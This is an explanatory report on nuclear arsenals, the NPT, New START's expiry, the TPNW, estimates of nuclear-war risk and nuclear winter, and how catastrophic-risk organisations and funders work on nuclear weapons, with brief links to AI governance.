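# Nuclear disarmament work by catastrophic-risk organisations and its lessons for AI governance

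## What are nuclear disarmament and arms control, and where do they stand now?

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction of nuclear weapons, with the goal of eliminating them. Governments have argued over it since 1946, under pressure from physicists, peace campaigners and, more recently, catastrophic-risk organisations, which are institutes, funders and campaigns that work to reduce the chance of events that could kill a large share of humanity. Several of these organisations also work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they often draw on the nuclear case when they propose ways to govern it. How well the nuclear case serves as a model depends on what the treaties require and how they have fared, including their setbacks in 2026.

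In ordinary speech, "disarmament" covers four activities that specialists distinguish. Disarmament in the strict sense aims to eliminate nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, is an example because states that join it give up any right to have them. In arms control, rivals agree to limit their weapons or how they use them, but each keeps an arsenal. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until February 2026, was an arms control treaty. Nonproliferation aims to prevent more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons, mainly through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Risk reduction aims to make war by accident or misreading less likely without limiting the number of weapons. The United States and Russia have an agreement to notify each other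 before they launch certain missiles. Russia and China have one too, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, but China has almost no risk-reduction agreements with the United States.

Disarmament and arms control overlap in practice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet missiles but left both countries with thousands of other weapons, so it can count as either. An abolitionist may well support a treaty as a step towards zero, while a believer in nuclear deterrence supports the same treaty as a way to make a permanent arsenal safer.

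### Who holds the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. They had roughly 12,187 warheads in total at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated. In the table, the military stockpile means warheads that the armed forces hold for use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

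| State | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States together account for about 86 percent of the total. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

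The total number of nuclear warheads is falling, but the number available for use is rising. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline since then happened in the 1990s. It still falls slightly every year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year to 9,745, and 2025 was the ninth consecutive year of increase, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total to start rising too in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up.

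All these figures are estimates, and matching numbers in the SIPRI chapter, the Federation's page and the Ban Monitor amount to one estimate, because Kristensen and Korda are behind the first two and the Federation also works on the third. The Russian estimate can be checked against an outside figure. The commander of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that the Russian stockpile held approximately 4,600 warheads, though Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is closer. The evidence for Israel, Pakistan and North Korea is much thinner. Governments are also disclosing less than they used to. Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, and France announced early in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

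### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member permanently renounces nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. In exchange, the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. The treaty has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

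One side of this exchange is much easier to verify than the other. Inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but they can't measure a government's willingness to negotiate. Article VI obliges members to pursue talks on "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race" and on disarmament, but it sets no numbers or deadline. This is the treaty's oldest dispute. The Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for nuclear restraint, accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of failing to meet their most basic duties under the article. Kristensen and colleagues say more cautiously that plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's objective and spirit. The five profess loyalty to the treaty. Their joint *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), published by the White House that January, stressed the importance of complying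 with their disarmament agreements and added that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes for as long as they exist. Because Article VI sets no deadline, a government can hold both positions without formally contradicting itself.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it, and all of them must consent to a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, as Jiji Press noted in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to produce one, and so did the four-week conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026, when its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put the draft to the members.

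By then, negotiators had removed most of the contentious language from the draft. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), which draws on the news agency AFP, they cut the reference to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations, the expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and the direct call on the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START. Accounts of the failure are vague about its cause. Jiji Press mentions differing views over disarmament, and Việt Nam News mentions only irreconcilable differences among several members. The treaty and all its obligations remain legally in force, and the next review is in 2031. Any damage is to the treaty's legitimacy, which is hard to measure.

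### New START and the year without limits

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It covered strategic forces, roughly the long-range missiles and bombers with which the United States and Russia can strike each other's territory. The treaty's terms, listed in Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on at most 700 missiles and heavy bombers. They also capped each side's launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, which limited the spare capacity that either side could bring into service in a crisis. Each side could inspect the other's facilities up to 18 times a year.

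These limits did not cover warheads in storage, nor did they cover shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,794. The counting rules for bombers were also generous. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and the United States 1,670. Both figures are above 1,550, but they include bombs stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count, so they are not evidence that either country broke the limit.

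Verification broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. In 2023 the two governments stopped exchanging the data on warheads and launchers that the treaty required. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, each side could check the other's compliance with the numerical limits only through its own intelligence.

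Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, as AP reported in *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). China refused, pointing to the size of its arsenal, and the United States does have about six times as many usable warheads. The United States is worried about how fast China's arsenal is growing. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had gone from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030, though Kristensen and colleagues caution that the 2030 projection depends on uncertain assumptions about silos, warheads per missile and the production of fissile material. The American worry looks stronger when launchers are counted, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China already had more launchers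 for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China would therefore look much weaker in a treaty that counted warheads than in one that counted launchers, and the three governments have not agreed on which to count, or even on whether to start negotiating.

American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva in late February and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day, according to UNN's *US holds talks with Russia and China on nuclear arms control*, which relays a Reuters report. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping and received a very positive response. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

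On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of all three countries had met jointly. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin conceded that the declaration contained no ambitious goals, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

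The pledge that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it at Geneva in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 agreement that cut strategic arsenals. The five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and no treaty followed. The pledge alone therefore predicts very little, and the promised dialogue is more important to watch. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a three-way agreement on notifying missile launches feasible, and notes that China voluntarily gave the United States and others advance notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Such an agreement would reduce risk without removing any warheads. The United States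 and Russia still carry out many of their cold-war risk-reduction measures, but for the first time since 1972 no binding limit applies to their strategic arsenals.

### The ban treaty

Unlike New START, which capped the arsenals of two countries, the TPNW bans its parties from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. States adopted it in 2017 after years of pressure from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and its allies. *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (Islands Business) reports 75 parties and 26 further signatories. The president of the UN General Assembly described these as a majority of the world's countries, which is true only if one includes the signatories that have yet to ratify. *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (Arete News,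 2026) points out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The ban therefore does not legally apply to any of the warheads in the table above.

The treaty's supporters know this. They argue that if enough states treat nuclear weapons as illegitimate, possessing them should become politically damaging. The treaty's first Review Conference was due to be held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and to draw up a framework for the next five years. In the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff, a sympathetic speaker, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. But she said it had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear-weapon states and, by itself, "is not an adequate response" to present dangers.

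She asked instead for the major powers to freeze the size of their forces, for Washington and Moscow to return to talks on a successor to New START, and for former testing states to reaffirm their moratoria. These are arms control measures, but she presented them to a disarmament conference as the first steps towards elimination. At the same meeting, ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear weapons responsibly. The two positions are compatible if arms control comes first and elimination follows, but they favour different priorities when a campaign has to decide what to work on for the next year.

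### Three terms from AI

Flatoff also called for technical talks on the use of AI in nuclear forces, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that governments can no longer deal with the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons separately. Discussions of AI governance use a few technical terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations or, more crudely, in specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

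## Why do catastrophic-risk organisations work on nuclear weapons?

Catastrophic-risk organisations compare risks before choosing which to work on. A common method is to consider how likely an event is, how bad it would be, how much effort already goes into preventing it, and how much difference more work could make. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, combines likelihood and severity into "scale" and calls the other two "neglectedness" and "solvability". Its *Nuclear weapons* puts current spending on the problem at around $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, but philanthropic spending at only around $30 million. The charity considers progress somewhat feasible and warns that well-meant work could do harm.

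How highly an organisation ranks nuclear weapons depends on which outcome it most wants to avoid. 80,000 Hours estimates the risk that nuclear war will cause extinction or permanent collapse over the next century at around 0.01 percent, and reports estimates from others of 0.005 to 1 percent. A risk of 0.01 percent is a fairly weak reason to work on nuclear weapons for someone who cares only about extinction, but the case is much stronger for someone who also wants to prevent wars that kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors.

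Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, looks for neglected work within the field. Its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes a pattern common to pandemics, climate change and nuclear war: the worst cases are disproportionately bad and disproportionately neglected. A funder can therefore favour grants that combine several of what Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* calls "impact multipliers", features that make one grant more effective than another. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* acknowledges deep uncertainty about the probability of nuclear war, its consequences and what would reduce the risk.

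### How likely is a nuclear war?

History is little help in estimating the probability of nuclear use. If the chance had been 1 percent in every year since 1945, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been about 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 92 percent. The record is compatible with both rates, but it counts against a yearly chance of 3 percent, which would have made 81 years without nuclear use only about 8 percent likely.

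If the yearly chance of nuclear war is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a 75-year lifetime, 1 percent a year gives about 53 percent, and 0.1 percent a year gives about 7 percent. 80,000 Hours uses a figure in between, 1 in 500 a year, which gives around 18 percent over a century. A constant rate is a simplification, since the danger was greater in October 1962 than in October 1992.

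Most published estimates of nuclear risk come from asking people. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of specialists for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Respondents explained each forecast in writing and spent a median of nine hours on the two surveys. A separate sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

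Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys, including a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The table gives median answers. The yearly rates for 2024 are converted using the formula above.

| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, Expert Political Judgment | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005, Lugar Survey | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
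| 2022, tournament | Nuclear weapons kill 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, tournament | Same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, Williams and colleagues | Same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024, Williams and colleagues | Same | 401 members of the public | 10% | 0.5% |

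Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different events. A single bomb on a city would count as an attack in the Lugar Survey but might kill far fewer than 10 million people. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, roughly the same yearly chance as superforecasters in 2024 gave one that kills 10 million. Any war that reaches the higher death toll also reaches the lower one, so the lower threshold should be more likely to be met. The two panels were different and answered two years apart, but the mismatch suggests that these figures are accurate to within a factor of several at best.

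It is also unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to 2045. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent. Williams and colleagues also asked all participants to guess the experts' median forecast. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the third whose guesses were most accurate. That may be a reason to discount the highest forecasts, though guessing colleagues' views is a different skill from predicting wars. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe.

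Respondents also estimated how much particular conflicts would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent, and thought an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. The median expert thought open fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk, but gave it only a 5 percent chance.

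### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known indicator of nuclear danger, represents how close humanity is to destroying itself as minutes or seconds to midnight, but does not give a probability. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and the Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight, partly because it "looked good to [her] eye", according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move it until he died in 1973. A board of 18 experts now meets twice a year and sets it annually.

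In January, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the Doomsday Clock's closest setting to midnight ever. The board cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of New START and possible new nuclear tests, but also climate change, dangerous biology, AI and the rise of autocracy. The Clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban missile crisis and at 17 minutes in 1991, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Comparing today's setting with the one after the Cuban missile crisis is a poor guide to how the risk of nuclear war alone has changed, because the board now considers several kinds of threat.

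*The Doomsday Clock*, an interview in The Walrus, describes the Clock's setting as a judgement, not a computer calculation, about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. A writer in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* objects to the metaphor's "faux precision", since the Clock doesn't measure anything. The objection seems right, because a second on the Clock doesn't correspond to any amount of risk, so no later event could show that 85 seconds was wrong and 100 correct. Forecasts of nuclear war are also judgements, but they name an event and a date, and a forecaster's record over many questions will show whether their probabilities are reliable. The Clock's makers say it exists to prompt action, and a vivid symbol may do that better than a median forecast with an interquartile range.

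### How bad would it be? The nuclear-winter dispute

Blast and burns would kill people mostly in the countries under attack, but nuclear winter could kill people everywhere. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, describes how this could happen. Detonations start fires, which may merge into a firestorm with a powerful rising column of hot air. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. In that case, land cools quickly, rainfall patterns shift, the ozone layer thins and harvests shrink.

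The most alarming projections come from researchers who model how large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate and, in turn, crops and fisheries. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would die from famine.

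In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons between India and Pakistan and found a much milder effect on the climate than earlier studies had. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier work had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed at altitudes where weather would soon remove it. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere of their climate model, the planet cooled about as much as in earlier models. The researchers therefore disagree mainly about how the fires behave, and much less about how the climate responds to soot. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban area with too little to burn, and that a dense city would send its smoke higher.

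There is some physical evidence that smoke can climb that far. Schiff's personal newsletter, *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite observations of smoke from Canada's 2017 forest fires lifting itself well into the stratosphere. However, a forest is a poor proxy for a city of concrete and steel.

The National Academies' committee left the matter unsettled. It found that the greatest uncertainties are what burns and what the fires emit, and how people and economies respond. It ran no models and estimated no death tolls. It also criticised some of the older, more frightening studies. Many had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist, and some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed that future modellers start from wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and from a single detonation. At the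 launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies urged less focus on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

Famine affecting billions of people is thus a serious possibility, and it matters a great deal for ranking risks even though nobody can yet give it a reliable probability. If the high estimates are right, a war between two countries with fewer than 400 warheads combined would be a global disaster, and South Asia deserves far more attention than its share of the world's arsenal suggests. Such a war would be terrible but mostly regional if Los Alamos is right.

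### Could outside work change the odds?

In their second survey, Williams and colleagues asked how six general policies would change the risk of catastrophe by 2045. They told respondents to count only each policy's own effects, not what its adoption might reveal about relations between governments. Respondents also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy after a decision made within about three years.

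| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| "Failsafe" reviews: each state looks for ways its forces could launch by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint risk framework for AI in nuclear command, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
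| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The median expert estimated that a nonprofit with $500 million could raise the chance of the crisis network being adopted from 15 to 25 percent. The experts' median estimate of the network's benefit was a 0.85 percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying that benefit by the 10-point increase in the chance of adoption gives a reduction of about 0.085 points, or roughly 1 in 1,200. The superforecasters' medians give about a tenth of that, so the case for funding depends heavily on whose forecasts one believes. Multiplying medians is crude, and Williams and colleagues warn against using their results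 to judge cost-effectiveness, partly because the question treats 10 million deaths and a billion as the same outcome.

Respondents rated some popular proposals poorly. Most thought that a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not change the risk at all. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract of a later article on the survey, notes that respondents judged this promise and ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons less important than crisis communication. But the survey can't rank every approach, because none of the 23 policies it tested across the general and regional questions would have abolished nuclear weapons or cut arsenals deeply. Its designers also concede that their list leaned "dove"-ish.

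### Abolition, smaller arsenals or crisis management

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis that divides the participants into hawks and doves. The hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to keep that risk as low as possible. Catastrophic-risk organisations share the doves' priority by definition, but they disagree about how to keep the risk lowest over decades.

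Abolitionists can argue that if nuclear war has any fixed yearly chance, however small, it becomes almost certain over a long enough period. 80,000 Hours, in notes to a podcast episode, accepts that the threat of retaliation makes nuclear war unlikely, but adds that a failure of deterrence would kill hundreds of millions of people or more. On this view, deterrence's good record is not reassuring, because a single failure would be catastrophic.

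However, the cumulative chance of nuclear war climbs towards certainty only if the yearly chance stops falling. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance of a war ever happening is only about 14 percent, even if the weapons never disappear. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that abolition also carries a danger, because governments would still know how to build the bomb. He warned that in a crisis they might race to rearm, and the first to finish would be strongly tempted to strike. An abolitionist can answer that a race lasting months leaves more time for diplomacy than missiles that arrive in half an hour. Which danger is greater depends heavily on whether inspectors could detect cheating early.

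Supporters of smaller and safer arsenals hope to keep deterrence while limiting the damage if it fails. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, so deterrence evidently doesn't require equal numbers. Fewer warheads could also mean fewer burning cities and less soot. The usual objection is that deep cuts might weaken deterrence, because an attacker could hope to destroy a small force in a first strike. Better surveillance makes this worry more serious. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), a brief for the Future of Life Institute, warns that a government may use its weapons rather than lose them if it believes its rival can find them all. Cuts could also unsettle allies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that doubts about American protection have already led some countries without nuclear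 weapons to consider acquiring them.

This reply is a strong argument against cutting to a few dozen vulnerable missiles, but a much weaker one against cutting from thousands of weapons to hundreds, provided that enough of those left could survive an attack. China's behaviour does not fully support either side. China relied on a small arsenal for decades, but its rapid expansion suggests that its leaders no longer think a small one is enough.

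Crisis management requires the least of governments, and it appeals to people who disagree about deterrence. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, experts who thought deterrence was inherently fragile and experts who thought it could be robust ranked the crisis network almost equally highly. Sceptics in the survey said that some states leave existing hotlines unanswered, that a government could use the network to spread false information, and that better communication does not resolve the disputes that lead to war. Failsafe reviews are similarly limited, since they address accidents and mistakes but not deliberate attacks.

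Organisations can pursue more than one aim. Chaudhry and Klein accept that nuclear weapons held by a few states may create a stable balance, but they also ask the United States to renounce first strikes, expand its hotlines, strengthen the NPT and reinforce the norms behind the TPNW.

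## What do these organisations do about nuclear weapons, and has it worked?

These organisations have to work through the governments that own warheads or can sign treaties. Some brief officials, some campaign among voters and smaller states, and some fund others to brief or campaign.

### Who does what

The oldest groups grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project. Scientists who had built the first bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945 because they believed that technically trained people have a duty to see that their work benefits humanity, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). It is now best known for its running estimate of the world's nuclear arsenals. Scientists from the same circle started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock. The Arms Control Association analyses treaties and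 lobbies for them. The Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, bring scientists from rival countries together in private.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the media owner Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, is much closer to government. Its chief executive is a former US army secretary, and her predecessor was a former energy secretary. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists spending of $23.2 million. The largest programme, biosecurity, cost $4.8 million. The two programmes on nuclear policy and nuclear materials together cost $6.8 million, about 30 percent of the total, though some of the $4.1 million for communications and education also went on nuclear campaigns. NTI takes no money from the US government, but it accepts money from companies, including the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, while promoting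 a safe expansion of nuclear power.

NTI mainly asks nuclear-armed governments to carry out failsafe reviews to guard against accidental or mistaken launches. In 2025 it discussed these reviews with Indian experts in New Delhi, Pakistani experts online and Chinese experts in Beijing. It also campaigned in Nevada, the only US state equipped for explosive nuclear tests, and won support from the hotel industry and the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce. The state legislature voted unanimously to urge the federal government to keep its moratorium on testing. NTI also advised the director Kathryn Bigelow on *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a single missile heading for the United States.

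ICAN focuses on recruiting states without nuclear weapons to the TPNW. Where a government is reluctant, ICAN asks city councils and members of parliament to press for accession. According to its *TPNW First Review Conference*, ICAN also offered to help coordinate statements, side events and lobbying for groups that told it in advance they planned to attend the 2026 meeting.

Institutes that study catastrophic risk in general treat nuclear war as one danger among several. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, mostly produce research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) combines grants, education and lobbying. The Alva Myrdal Centre, at Uppsala University in Sweden, specialises in nuclear disarmament.

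Much of this work depends on a few funders, and they don't agree on strategy. Ploughshares Fund promotes smaller arsenals and nonproliferation, according to a grant list from the MacArthur Foundation. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, believes that a small circle of decision-makers and advisers shapes nuclear policy. To reach them, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the fund pays for research that officials can use when a political opening comes, and for training technical experts who may enter government. It also supports unofficial dialogues between experts and retired officials from rival countries, known as "track 2", or "track 1.5" when serving officials join them. The fund's first priority is "future-proofing nuclear deterrence", an aim that ICAN would reject.

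Founders Pledge also favours dialogues, but its largest grant of 2025 was $400,000 for research on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun, according to its *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports NTI but has kept nuclear weapons a small part of its giving.

### The money after MacArthur

The field is small and has been shrinking for decades. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to Persbo and Seyle's *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025). In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Toma used records from the network of peace and security funders she led to estimate private giving for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. Other estimates range from about $30 million (80,000 Hours) to $81 million, probably because they cover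 different years and define nuclear work differently. Even the highest estimate is a tiny fraction of the $63.4 billion that, according to Toma, the US government spends on nuclear weapons each year.

The MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, roughly a third of Toma's total, though other estimates put its share nearer half. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. Persbo and Seyle report that its board had hoped to halt the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025, and had decided that this was no longer realistic. The foundation chose to leave rather than set a more modest goal. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, thought the timing was bad because the United States was on poor terms with both Russia and China.

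The MacArthur Foundation eased its exit from nuclear security funding with final grants, of which its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists 42. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that the largest share of the early final grants, $9.2 million, went to dialogue on nuclear issues. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organisation. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000 each.

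| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur, yearly average | about $15 million | 2014–2020 |
| MacArthur, final grants | over $30 million | 2020–2023 |
| Consortium, initial pledge | $10.2 million | two years from April 2025 |
| Consortium, first 12 grants | $5.44 million | January 2026 |
| Carnegie Corporation, separate grants to 20 organisations | $8.2 million | January 2026 |
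| Founders Pledge fund, 10 grants for all catastrophic risks | $1.68 million | 2025 |

The consortium's pledge comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of that isn't new money, since Carnegie was already one of the field's largest funders. Carnegie also still makes grants of its own, as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) shows. Longview narrows the gap with its separate giving, which it expected in 2022 to be around $10 million a year. On that basis, Toma forecast that the field would be only about $5 million a year short once MacArthur's last grants ran out. She still considered the field badly underfunded, though she was arguing for new donors, and a fund at Founders Pledge had helped pay for her report.

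Demand far exceeds what the consortium can fund. It chose its first 12 projects from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Nine of the 12 received less than $500,000, which Axios had reported as the likely minimum. Longview valued the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than 12 times the sum awarded. The winners included a Massachusetts Institute of Technology feasibility study on how to verify the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and new University of Wisconsin–Madison modelling of the effects of nuclear war. None of the 12 project titles mentions abolition. Decisions on a second round, with grants of $50,000 to $1 million, were due in late autumn or winter 2026, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

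Factors other than a shortage of donations also limit this work. The Founders Pledge fund took in $8.3 million in 2025 and had $7.5 million available in December, more than four times what it had granted that year. It planned to grant most of that over the following quarters.

### How to tell whether any of it works

It is hard to prove that these groups have succeeded, because success means that a war didn't happen. James McKeon, a programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation, told Axios that "it's a success every single day that a nuclear weapon is not used", but added that the foundation wanted to be more specific. Persbo and Seyle quote Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur official, who observed that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the cold war.

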